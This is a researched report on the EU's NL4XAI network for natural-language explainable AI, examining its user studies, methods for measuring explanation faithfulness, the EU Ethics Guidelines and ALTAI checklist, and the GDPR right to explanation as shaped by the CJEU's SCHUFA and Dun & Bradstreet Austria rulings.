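# NL4XAI, EU trustworthy AI policy and the right to explanation

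## The NL4XAI network and its case for explanations in ordinary language

NL4XAI, short for "Interactive Natural Language Technology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence", was a doctoral training network that the European Union funded from 2019 to 2024. Its researchers worked on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that explain their decisions in ordinary written or spoken sentences. They justified the work partly by European policy, in which three texts bear on the right to explanation, a person's legal claim to learn the reasons for a decision about them. These are the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group of the European Commission published in 2019; the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018; and the AI Act, which was still a draft for most of the network's existence.

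Guidelines of this kind are not legally binding, whereas the articles of an EU regulation apply directly as law in every member state. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, set out the legislator's reasons and help courts interpret the articles, but they cannot create rights or duties on their own.

### Origins, structure and output

Jose M. Alonso-Moral, who signs most of his papers as Alonso, dates the idea for the NL4XAI network to 2016 in the 2026 retrospective *The NL4XAI program*. He was then a visiting researcher at the University of Aberdeen under Ehud Reiter and Kees van Deemter, specialists in natural language generation (NLG), the automatic production of text from data. That year the American defence research agency DARPA published its challenge on explainable AI (XAI), and Alonso-Moral happened to attend a talk on the EU's Marie Curie training networks. He began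 to plan a network combining XAI and NLG. At a conference in 2018 he discussed a preliminary programme with Reiter, van Deemter, Albert Gatt, Claire Gardent and Mariët Theune. All five joined the proposal, which the EU approved in 2019.

CiTIUS, a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, coordinated the network. Alonso-Moral counts 20 institutions: 10 grant beneficiaries and 10 partner organisations. When the University of Malta announced the final conference for May 2024, it listed Aberdeen, Utrecht, Delft, Twente and Warsaw among the universities, and Indra, Accenture, Orange and Trivago among the companies.

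The network's 11 doctoral projects fell under four research pillars. Four projects dealt with designing explainable models and explaining existing ones, including Bayesian networks (webs of linked probabilities) and logical formulas. Two dealt with language generation and two with argumentation technology, which organises an exchange of reasons and objections. The last three concerned the interface between system and person. According to the University of Twente's *Interactive Natural Language Technology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, researchers there planned to test whether a conversational agent becomes easier to understand when it copies the user's word choice and sentence structure, as people do with each other. Another interface project, at Indra, began as work on explaining company contracts and ended as a thesis on process mining by Luca Nannini, whose policy papers are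 covered in the section on the AI Act.

Sixteen researchers from 11 countries worked on these 11 projects, because five of the first recruits resigned and the network had to replace them. Seven had completed their doctorates by the time of the retrospective. Alonso-Moral expected three more theses during 2026, and one project will end without a thesis. He counts 58 publications (36 conference papers, 11 journal articles, 4 book chapters and the 7 theses) and 9 datasets.

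### Black boxes and faithful explanations

In *Towards Harnessing Natural Language Generation to Explain Black-box Models*, Mariotti, Alonso and Gatt (2020) give the example of an applicant who asks an AI system why it refused a loan. The system replies that its model estimates an 80% probability of default. When the applicant asks where that figure comes from, the system answers that the average is 60% and that unemployment and holdings of less than $50,000 raise the risk. The applicant then asks what would get the loan approved, and the system answers that a job and another account would lower the probability to 30%, which would be enough. This last answer is a counterfactual explanation: it states what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

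The model in such a case may be a black box, meaning that people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the processing in between. Large neural networks are the usual example. Mariotti and colleagues contrast black boxes with white boxes, such as small decision trees, whose steps a person can read, and with gray boxes, which people can inspect but which rely on probabilities or degrees of truth that most people find hard to interpret. XAI refers to methods that let people understand how a system works or why it gave a certain output. An XAI method applied to the loan model might list factors with a number beside each, and NLG would turn that list into the sentence about unemployment and savings.

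Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the system actually did, and an explanation can sound plausible without being faithful. Suppose the loan model had actually marked the applicant down mainly for their postcode. The sentence about unemployment would read just as well, and the applicant would go looking for a job that made little difference to the result. Many XAI methods carry this risk because they treat the model as a black box and work out an explanation afterwards from its inputs and outputs. Mariotti and colleagues warn that such an explanation "might not actually represent the real computation happening". Better wording cannot fix this, since an NLG system can only put into words what the XAI method supplies.

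### The argument step by step

The network gave its reasoning in the grant text, published as *Making it easier for machines to explain their decisions* on CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research. Twelve of its senior members, Alonso, Barro and colleagues (2021), gave it again in a position paper, *Interactive Natural Language Technology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The network's first report to the Commission, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, repeats the opening of the argument almost word for word. Some steps of the argument are explicit in these documents, but readers have to supply others.

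The network's stated starting point is Polanyi's paradox, the idea, named after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, that people know more than they can explain because they absorb much of their knowledge unconsciously. "The same applies", the members wrote, to AI systems that learn from data. They did not defend the comparison, and it is a loose one. Engineers can print out every number in a trained neural network, which nobody can do with a person's tacit knowledge. But the engineers lack a translation of those numbers into terms a person could use.

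In *NLG and Explainable AI*, a blog post written shortly before the project began, Reiter (2019) observes that he recognises hundreds of faces but cannot explain how. He could describe his son well enough for a stranger to find him, "but this description is not the way I identify him". The description would help the stranger but would not be a faithful account of how Reiter recognises his son. If learned systems resemble people in this respect, the paradox is equally a reason to want explanations from them and to distrust the fluent ones.

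The network's case also rests on an explicit legal premise, that EU law gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that affect them, whether a person or a machine makes them. The section on the GDPR examines that claim.

The network's documents leave a gap in their argument about non-experts. They promise AI that "even non-expert users" can employ, but the argument depends on a different claim, that most people affected by decisions are not experts. That is easy to accept for loans or job applications, but those people need not be the ones who use the system. The imagined loan applicant questions the AI directly, but a bank could let only its staff use the system, and the applicant would then depend on them for an explanation. An explanation that helps a loan officer work with the system might not help the customer.

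The network states that people explain things to one another in words, but its documents disagree on how much follows from this. The grant text presents explanations in language "as a complement to visualization tools". The abstract of the later position paper calls language "the preferred modality among humans" and treats visualization as the complement. That claim needs more evidence than the grant text's, which requires only that words add something to charts. In earlier work, *Building Cognitive Cities with Explainable Artificial Intelligent Systems*, Alonso and Mencar describe a household energy report that combined text and graphs to make it as easy to interpret as possible.

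The project's title refers to dialogue, but the reason for it comes from a paper by individual members. Drawing on social science research, Mariotti and two colleagues point out that any event has a long causal history and that each listener cares about a different small part of it. A good explanation therefore depends on who receives it and develops through questions and answers. Existing XAI methods mostly answered one fixed question each, such as how much every feature contributed or what minimal change would alter the result, and the three knew of almost no system that adapted to the person asking.

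The network's documents never quite conclude that explanations in words, with charts alongside, open decisions to scrutiny and challenge, though this should follow from the points above. The benefits they name are trustworthy systems and new products and services. According to the position paper, researchers still lack "cheap but reliable" measures of scrutability, the ease with which people can detect a system's mistakes. One of the paper's four research objectives calls for "non-biased, effective and persuasive explanations", but persuasion can work against scrutiny, because a persuasive account of a mistaken refusal makes the applicant less likely to contest it. Mariotti and colleagues cite a related warning from Herman (2017) that, because people like simple explanations, developers who rely too heavily on human ratings may build systems that are persuasive when they ought to be transparent.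 Challenging a decision also requires somebody with a duty to hear the challenge, which only law or institutional rules can provide.

### Evidence for the "preferred modality"

The position paper offers no evidence for the claim that people prefer explanations in language. Mariotti and colleagues cited the paper in the year the network first presented it, when they called natural language "particularly attractive". In the retrospective, Alonso-Moral traces the claim to an informal conversation with Reiter in Aberdeen and calls it the main motto behind NL4XAI. In his version, language is the preferred modality "for humans to convey explanations". This describes how people give explanations, and it does not follow that the people who receive them prefer words or understand them better.

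In *An Exploratory Study on the Benefits of using Natural Language*, Alonso, Ramos-Soto and colleagues (2017) tested whether people understand a fuzzy system's decision more easily when they also get a textual interpretation of it. A fuzzy system applies if-then rules with graded terms, so a leaf can count as "long" to a certain degree. The study's fuzzy classifiers sorted leaves, and respondents to a web survey judged the decisions. According to the abstract, the survey supported the hypothesis that the text makes decisions easier to understand.

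The result fits the modest claim of the grant text better than the motto. Respondents received text in addition to other information, so the hypothesis was that adding text helps, not that text works better than a chart. An expert wrote the texts by hand, following Reiter and Robert Dale's NLG method, so the study shows what good explanatory prose can do but provides little evidence of what software can produce. The fuzzy classifiers were also gray boxes, built with GUAJE, software designed for interpretable systems. The expert therefore had readable rules to start from, which a neural network would not provide.

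At Reiter's suggestion, the team also showed the explanations to a professor of ecology at Aberdeen, who struggled with some of them because they described leaves by features that botanists do not normally use. Reiter (2019) concludes in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI* that explanations for end users have to match how those users think and talk about the subject.

The study's title calls it exploratory, and its abstract looks forward to further experiments. Yet Alonso and Mencar wrote in the same year that the benefits of combining fuzzy systems with NLG had been "empirically shown", and Alonso, Ramos-Soto and colleagues likewise treated the benefits of language as established in *Explainable AI Beer Style Classifier*. The latter paper reports a small survey in which 26 people rated automatically generated explanations of how a system had classified beers by style.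 On a scale of one to five, they gave 3.61 for whether the information helped them understand the decision, 2.98 for whether the text was clear as written, and 4.05 for whether an explanation helped them trust the system. Without a comparison group, these figures cannot show an advantage for language. It is a little worrying that trust scored highest and clarity lowest, especially since the explanations might not have reflected how the system made its decisions. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to interpret, chose the beer style. If a single readable tree agreed, the system explained the answer by the path through that tree. The two could agree on the style for different reasons without the reader being able to tell.

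A fairer test came from Aberdeen, outside the NL4XAI network. In *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on German credit data and picked a refusal that the data showed to be wrong, the sort of decision an applicant would want to dispute. They used LIME, a common XAI method that approximates a black box around one case with a simpler model, to list nine factors and their influence. Of 39 participants, 16 saw the list as a table of numbers and 23 saw a generated text covering the same factors.

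| Measure | Table of numbers | Text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported understanding (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 4.35 | text significantly higher |
| Trust in a decision explained this way (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.35 | no significant difference |
| Naming the most influential factor (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.91 | no significant difference |
| Picking out factors in the applicant's favour (0 to 1) | 0.90 | 0.64 | table significantly better |
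| Picking out factors against the applicant (0 to 1) | 0.93 | 0.83 | no significant difference |
| Judging whether the decision was close (1 is correct) | 2.00 | 1.30 | text significantly better |

People who read the text felt that they understood more, but they did clearly worse on one of the four comprehension questions. Their one clear success may have come from the text giving the total influence on each side, 81% against 19%, while readers of the table had to add up the numbers themselves. The study is small and covers a single decision, and 35 of the 39 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so little can be concluded from it about the general public. The table was also a weak comparison, because it printed influences to sixteen or more decimal places, and nobody saw a chart. Still, a gap between felt and actual understanding is a serious problem for an applicant who has been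 wrongly refused. Forrest and colleagues thought it would have been better to ask whether the decision should be challenged.

Mariotti and colleagues mention one result comparing text with pictures. Gale and colleagues (2018) added written explanations to a system that detects fractures, and medical readers found these more trustworthy than visual ones. However, the readers were professionals, and the study measured trust. The position paper also lists as an open problem how an explanation's effectiveness depends on the user, the context and the form chosen. This is hard to reconcile with the general preference for language in its abstract.

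Reiter acknowledges that an explanation in words can also be a less accurate description of the model. A statistical model might estimate a man's risk of lung cancer at 6% by combining his age, sex, schooling, smoking and family history. People understand a short story more easily: he has smoked a pack a day for fifty years, so he may develop cancer even though it does not run in his family. Reiter thinks this story is probably the better explanation for human readers, although nothing in the model corresponds to "so" or "even though".

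The network's researchers later worked on this problem. Alonso-Moral singles out ShapGAP, a measure he published with Mariotti and Adarsa Sivaprasad in 2023. It is used to judge whether a simple stand-in model is faithful to the black box it explains, beyond whether the two give the same answers. A later paper from CiTIUS, *Generating trustworthy explanations with a language model enriched by fuzzy rule-based systems*, uses a large language model to put the output of a fuzzy system into words and tests the resulting medical explanations for hallucinations, which are statements the model has made up.

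## The EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI as the network's standard

The NL4XAI network tied its experiments more closely to the voluntary Ethics Guidelines than to any other EU text. In June 2018, the European Commission brought together 52 independent members from academia, industry and civil society as the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which wrote the guidelines. According to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group's December 2018 draft drew more than 500 comments, and the final version followed on 8 April 2019.

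### Explicability and the seven requirements

The Guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, with robustness covering both the technology and the social setting in which people use it. One of the four ethical principles they start from is explicability, which calls for transparent processes, openly stated purposes and decisions that are explainable as far as possible. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, read explicability as a condition for understanding and challenging a system's decisions. They add that indirect measures, such as a simpler stand-in model, may have to suffice where a system's behaviour is not deterministic. The need for explicability rises with the risk, so it is greater for a refused mortgage than for a poor film recommendation.

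From the principles the expert group derived seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and supervise the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: organisations protect personal data, look after its quality and control access to it.
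- Transparency: people can trace and understand the system's decisions, and they know its limits.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people, including future generations, and does not harm the environment.
- Accountability: someone is responsible for the results, auditors can examine the system, and people can obtain redress.

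Transparency, which bears most directly on the network's work, has three parts: traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means keeping records of the data and steps behind a decision so that someone can reconstruct it later. Explainability means that people can understand the decision, with an explanation adapted to the recipient, whether a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do. In the refused loan example, a bank that did all this would keep a record of the data the model used, give the applicant reasons they could follow, and disclose that a model had assessed the application and what its known weaknesses were.

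The network worked mainly on explainability. The Guidelines' call for explanations adapted to the recipient supports the network's interest in dialogue, since a person's questions can show what that person wants to know. It gives less support to the claim that language is the preferred modality, because the Guidelines leave the form of an explanation open, and a chart may serve a credit analyst, for example, better than a paragraph.

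### The assessment list

The Guidelines came with a draft list of questions for checking a system against the seven requirements. More than 350 stakeholders took part in a trial of the list between June and December 2019. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group then shortened the list, separated legal obligations more clearly from recommendations and removed some adjectives that were open to interpretation. It presented the final version, known as ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) describes ALTAI as a checklist for organisations that develop or deploy AI.

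These organisations assess themselves and may drop or add questions to suit their sector. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020), a law firm's summary, noted that no certification scheme existed for companies to show they had followed the list.

Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, found only two questions about explanation in ALTAI. One is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" The other is whether the organisation continuously surveys users on whether they understand the decisions. Winikoff and his co-authors consider this too little guidance for anyone who has to build or judge an explanation.

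In the loan experiment by Forrest and colleagues, a bank that relied on surveying users about whether they understood would have favoured the text and missed that the text's readers did worse on one of the comprehension questions.

Both questions also refer only to users. Elsewhere ALTAI mentions "end-users or subjects", and the subject of a loan decision is the applicant. If only the bank's staff use the model, the bank could answer yes to both questions without explaining anything to the person it turned down. The Guidelines are broader and call for explanations adapted to the stakeholder concerned.

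Neither question addresses faithfulness. If a system gave a plausible but invented reason for every refusal, and its users reported that they understood, the organisation could still truthfully give the desired answers. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework that still builds on ALTAI's transparency requirement, is stricter. Under its measures, explanations address the main factors that influenced an output, so an explanation that named unemployment when the model had relied on the applicant's postcode would not qualify. The organisation also evaluates whether users adequately understand the system, including its limitations and uncertainties.

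### What the network committed to

In their position paper, Alonso and colleagues wrote that the doctoral researchers would do significant experimental work with human participants and would "accordingly" follow the Guidelines. They expected this to lead to general methods for producing and evaluating explanations. The link is a little odd, because the Guidelines concern the design and use of AI systems, while research ethics covers the treatment of people in experiments. Alonso and colleagues probably meant that the explanation systems being tested should meet the seven requirements.

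The network's members took their definition of explicability from a 2018 paper by Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who used the word to cover both transparency and accountability. The Guidelines make accountability a separate requirement that includes redress, but none of the network's four research objectives deals with redress.

The network's first report to the Commission, published by CORDIS, makes a stronger commitment, stating that the validation of XAI "must be done in compliance with the assessment list" and in line with the GDPR and the EU's regulation for AI. "Compliance" is too strong a word for a voluntary list that has no pass mark and lets organisations pick the questions they find relevant. An organisation can use ALTAI to judge for itself whether a system complies with the seven requirements. The commitment would have been definite if the network had specified which questions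 it would answer, for which systems, and where it would publish the answers.

The report to the Commission includes no completed assessment, and Alonso-Moral's 2026 retrospective mentions neither ALTAI nor the Guidelines. It notes only that the programme also "handled" ethics, alongside training, dissemination and management. An outside reader therefore cannot check from these documents whether the network kept its promise.

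In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), other researchers carried out such an assessment by applying ALTAI to SMIRK, a driver-assistance system. They went through the seven requirements in order, set aside the questions that did not apply, reported their findings on the rest and published a supporting document for cross-checking. For instance, they dropped the questions about people forming unhealthy relationships with a system because driver assistance offers no social interaction.

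Some of the questions that the SMIRK team set aside would have been relevant to NL4XAI. One of the network's projects dealt with personalised explanations by virtual characters, and people may well respond socially to such characters. ALTAI also includes a question about whether a system could interfere with a user's decision-making in an undesirable way. This bears on the network's project in Delft, where Alisa Rieger studied interventions against cognitive bias. In 2024, Rieger and three colleagues published a paper on nudges against confirmation bias (the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs) in web searches on debated topics. Its subtitle, "Support vs. manipulation", refers to the same concern.

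### Reiter's challenges and the network's studies with people

In the position paper, all the doctoral researchers share responsibility for three challenges from Reiter's 2019 paper on natural-language explanations. These challenges are more specific than ALTAI and a better standard for judging the experiments.

The first is evaluation. The field lacked cheap and reliable measures of trust and scrutability, as well as fair general metrics for explanations, and researchers did not know how well automatic scores matched human judgement. The position paper distinguishes two kinds of human evaluation. In an intrinsic evaluation, people judge the text itself, for example by rating its clarity. An extrinsic evaluation measures whether the text helps them do something, such as decide whether to contest a refusal. ALTAI's survey question requires only an intrinsic evaluation.

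Another challenge, data quality, is that users should learn how problems in the data have influenced a result. If a lender's model had been trained on data from few self-employed applicants, a self-employed person would want to know that before accepting its estimate. Disclosing such problems corresponds to the Guidelines' requirement that people know a system's limitations. The remaining challenge, explanation effectiveness, is to work out how an explanation's success depends on the subject, the user, the context, the degree of interaction, the amount of detail and the presentation. Without this knowledge, nobody can reliably adapt an explanation to its recipient as the Guidelines require.

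According to Alonso-Moral, Reiter taught the network's researchers that evaluation should be rigorous and reproducible, and most of them ran user studies. Alonso-Moral gives the example of Eduardo Calò, who collected human judgements of the naturalness of texts that express logical formulas in words. Calò then examined whether existing automatic metrics came closer to those judgements when they also took account of formulaic language. However, a sentence can sound natural and still misstate the formula.

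A 2024 paper by Adarsa Sivaprasad and Reiter is closer to what the Guidelines ask for. It concerns how to tell patients, in words, about the uncertainty of models that predict their medical risk. A figure such as a 6% risk of lung cancer looks exact, but the model may have been trained on few patients like the one reading the figure. A doctor might notice this and discount the number, but a patient reading alone depends on the explanation to learn it. The problem therefore involves both the data quality challenge and the requirement to fit explanations to the listener. Communicating uncertainty also makes the text harder to write, because honest qualifications make it longer.

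The strength of such studies as evidence depends partly on whether other researchers can repeat them. The retrospective cites a 2023 paper by Belz and colleagues whose title refers to "the impossibility of assessing the reproducibility of previous human evaluations" in language processing and attributes this to missing information, unresponsive authors and experimental flaws. The network shared its outputs openly on the repository Zenodo, which should help with at least the missing information.

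### The faithfulness objection

The main objection to the network's programme is that better writing makes a system's unfaithful explanations more convincing. User studies cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because readers see only the text. Winikoff and colleagues argue that an explanation that does not reflect the actual reasons can be worse than none, because it can mislead. Their scoresheet therefore includes "veracity", for which the assessor rates the reliability of a system's explanations as low or high and records what the developers did to ensure it.

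They describe two ways of getting reliable explanations. Developers can generate them directly from the part of the system that makes the decision, or from a log of what it did. Alternatively, they can build a proxy, a separate model that imitates the original, and explain that. A proxy's explanation may not match the original system's real reasons, so developers have to test it, for instance by changing a supposed reason in a hypothetical case and checking whether the system's behaviour changes. If the loan model refuses an applicant "because of unemployment", changing only the applicant's status to employed should improve the result.

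Credit data show how inaccurate a proxy can be. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) compares LIME, the method that Forrest and colleagues used, with five other explanation methods on three datasets. Everyone who fits a faithful explanation should get the same decision from the model, so a person who fits an explanation but gets the opposite decision is a false positive. LIME had false positive rates of 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%, while the other five methods all had rates of zero. The 15.71% rate is for German credit data, which the loan experiment also used. These rates may not apply to the neural network in that experiment, but the participants' answers could not have revealed this sort of error.

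The network answers the objection mainly with ways to measure faithfulness. The first doctoral project set out to explain black boxes through "grey-box twin models", which are proxies in the sense of Winikoff and colleagues, so it needed a way to test whether a twin is good. The usual test counts how often the two models give the same answer. But if the unemployed in this town mostly live in a few postcodes, a twin of the loan model could refuse the same applicants while relying on unemployment where the original relies on postcode. The twin would score well and still give applicants the wrong reason.

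ShapGAP, the measure by Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso-Moral, addresses this problem. It is named after SHAP, an XAI method that assigns each input feature a share of the credit or blame for a prediction. Comparing these shares between the original and its twin can reveal a difference that the answers alone would not show.

Later work by other researchers supports the reasoning behind ShapGAP. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple stand-ins to neural networks that predict quantities. Some matched the network's outputs closely but missed whatever made the network more accurate than simpler models, and several predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data. Eshbaugh measured predictive accuracy rather than the reasons behind predictions, but the result also shows that close agreement can hide an important difference. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off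 of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) warns that explanations from a stand-in and from the original can differ by an arbitrarily large amount, enough for models that behave differently to receive the same explanation.

ShapGAP depends on SHAP, so if SHAP describes both models wrongly in the same way, the gap will be small and falsely reassuring. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that researchers often check SHAP and LIME by removing features and watching how the prediction changes, and that such checks have severe limitations as measures of faithfulness. In 2024, Mariotti and several colleagues addressed this problem for language processing with TextFocus, which assesses the faithfulness of feature attribution methods. These methods score how much each part of a text, such as a word, contributed to a model's output. If a model marks a complaint as urgent,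 a method might attribute the decision mostly to the word "fire", which would be faithful only if that word really drove the decision.

Large language models add another point at which an explanation can go wrong. A program that fills in fixed sentence patterns can report only the factors it receives, whereas a language model may fluently add a reason of its own. The later CiTIUS paper in which a language model puts a fuzzy system's output into words tests for such additions when it checks for hallucinations. This kind of test compares the text with the language model's input, so it cannot reveal an earlier error in the XAI method. The fuzzy system reduces that danger if its own readable rules make the decision, because the explanation then comes directly from those rules. For a black box, developers would need to check both the XAI method and the wording.

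The network went further on faithfulness than the list it had promised to comply with, since neither of ALTAI's two questions about explanation required ShapGAP or TextFocus. But these measures assess models and attributions, which the loan applicant does not see. A more direct test of the objection would give some readers a faithful explanation of a mistaken refusal and others an equally fluent but unfaithful one, then record who decides to contest the refusal.

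## The GDPR and the network's claim that a right to explanation exists

The NL4XAI network treated a refused applicant's legal right to an explanation as settled. Its grant text on CORDIS asserts that EU law gives people "a right to explanation" when a decision affects them, whether a person or an AI system makes it. The project description published with it extends the right to "any decision that affects them". The 2021 position paper relies on the same claim. The grant text does not name a law, but the GDPR was the obvious candidate because it regulates automated decisions and the AI Act did not yet exist.

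Carles Sierra, a research professor at one of the participating institutes, was more cautious. In *Scientists and companies join forces to 'teach' AI to explain itself*, a news item from the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), he said that legal recognition of the right to explanation as a digital right was "currently under debate", especially where an AI's decisions can significantly affect people's lives. That was a fair account of the law while the network was running.

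### What the GDPR grants

In the GDPR, the data subject is the person whose data an organisation uses, and the controller is the organisation that decides how and why to use the data. Five provisions and one recital are relevant to the claimed right to explanation.

| Provision | What the data subject gets | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Notice of automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its significance and likely consequences | The controller collects data from the person |
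| Article 14 | The same information | The controller obtains the data elsewhere |
| Article 15 | The same information, and access to the personal data | The person asks for it |
| Article 22(1) | A right not to be subject to a solely automated decision | The decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and no exception applies |
| Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a way to contest the decision | The controller relies on the exception for contracts or for explicit consent |
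| Recital 71 | The safeguards above, and "an explanation of the decision reached" | Solely automated decisions with significant effects |

A third exception in Article 22 covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, and that law must then provide safeguards of its own.

The network's claim is much broader than these provisions. If a loan officer reads an application and refuses it on their own judgement, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant has no clear right under Articles 13 to 15 to learn the logic of the decision. Article 22 will not normally cover an automated film recommendation either, because it has no significant effect. The duty to give information about the logic applies "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers, so controllers may owe it in other cases, but the wording does not guarantee this. The word "explanation" occurs only in Recital 71, which cannot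 create a right on its own.

Some people have a wider claim to an explanation under other rules. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) points out that France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to an explanation of automated decisions into national law. Philosophers have also argued that people often have a legal or moral right to an explanation, whether or not a machine is involved, but this is still much narrower than the project description's claim, which covers "any decision".

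The GDPR gives the network better support on the form of explanations. Article 12 requires controllers to use "clear and plain language", and Recital 58 adds visualisation "where appropriate". This is close to the grant text's position that language and charts complement each other. However, a fixed letter could also meet the plain-language requirement, without any dialogue or NLG system.

### The dispute among scholars

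Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman were the first to argue that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, which they derived from Articles 13 to 15 and the right to contest a decision in Article 22(3). Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) outline such an argument in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to know the logic of the processing, so that knowledge is a legitimate interest that controllers must safeguard under Article 22(3). Recital 71 suggests that the legislator meant the safeguards to include an explanation of the individual decision.

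Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi rejected this claim in 2017. They saw no need to consult the recital because they found "no ambiguities" in the minimum safeguards of Article 22(3), which lists three safeguards and does not include an explanation. They accepted that people have a "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. On their reading, a bank would have to tell applicants what sort of data its scoring uses, but not why it had refused a particular applicant. They also conceded that their reading was "only one possible future", since the courts might decide otherwise. The network's members took their definition of explicability from Floridi's 2018 paper, but asserted a legal right that he had denied.

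Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered later in 2017 that the argument had paid too little attention to the word "meaningful" in Articles 13 to 15. They proposed a functional reading, in which information is meaningful if it enables people to exercise their rights under the GDPR and human rights law. A general account of credit scoring would hardly meet this test, because an applicant cannot use it to identify what went wrong in her own case. This reading bases the right on the articles themselves, so the case for the right no longer depends on a recital, which was its weakest point.

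Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right would be much use even if it existed. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) summarises Edwards and Veale's warning about the "illusion of a legal right". Useful explanations are technically hard to produce, so companies might escape responsibility for poor automated decisions by attaching any explanation, even one nobody could use to challenge the result. Edwards and Veale preferred measures that improve the decisions, such as data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation examines the risks before it starts processing data. The objection applies directly to NL4XAI, because an NLG system can easily attach a fluent explanation to every refusal.

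Gyevnar and his two co-authors also criticised XAI researchers for repeatedly justifying their designs by citing the right to explanation while its existence and scope were contested and no court had ruled on it. The network's documents fit that description well. The first papers in the dispute appeared about two years before the EU approved the grant, yet the grant text mentions no disagreement. The three also objected that XAI researchers treat transparency as an end in itself, whereas in law it serves other purposes, such as holding someone accountable. They expected this difference to persist even if the courts confirmed the right.

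### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, ruled in a case involving the credit agency SCHUFA. A German lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving a negative assessment from the agency. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

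This division of labour left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation. The agency knew how it had calculated the score but claimed to have made no decision, while the lender had made the decision but generally would not know how the agency calculates scores. The CJEU (2023) closed this gap by treating the score itself as the automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient, so the score significantly affected the applicant. The CJEU also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it to be protected.

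The judgment brings the law somewhat closer to the network's claim that a right to explanation exists, because having a loan officer at the end of the process no longer rules out Article 22. But how strongly a lender must draw on a score for Article 22 to apply is still open to argument, and the reasoning concerns a score that one company passes to another. A bank that calculates its own scores and has staff review them could argue that its case is different. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right for certain high-risk systems.

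### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

SCHUFA did not settle what the person is entitled to be told. The Court of Justice answered that question on 27 February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic, and the agency went to court, citing a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 a federal court found this explanation insufficient, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK sued again.

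In the second case, the Vienna court noticed that the information the agency had sent to CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, although the profiling the operator relied on had rated her a bad risk for a payment of €10 a month. A court-appointed expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals behind those values. The expert also wanted it to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

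In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The court used Recital 71 to interpret the article, but the right itself comes from the article, much as Selbst and Powles had argued. Its main reason was that people who do not understand the grounds for a decision cannot effectively contest it. Since the court was interpreting a regulation that had applied since 2018, the network was correct that EU law contained such a right, but wrong about its breadth and premature in calling it settled.

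The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, even when the process is complex. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. The judges suggested that, for profiling like this, the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result.

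The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The agency must explain how its actual profiling produced the bad result, and the account of equal weighting is not enough if that weighting led to a good one. However, the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list or require the agency to give CK other people's scores for comparison. She can check whether her own data are correct under a different part of Article 15, but she will probably need the authority or a court to find out whether the explanation matches the calculation.

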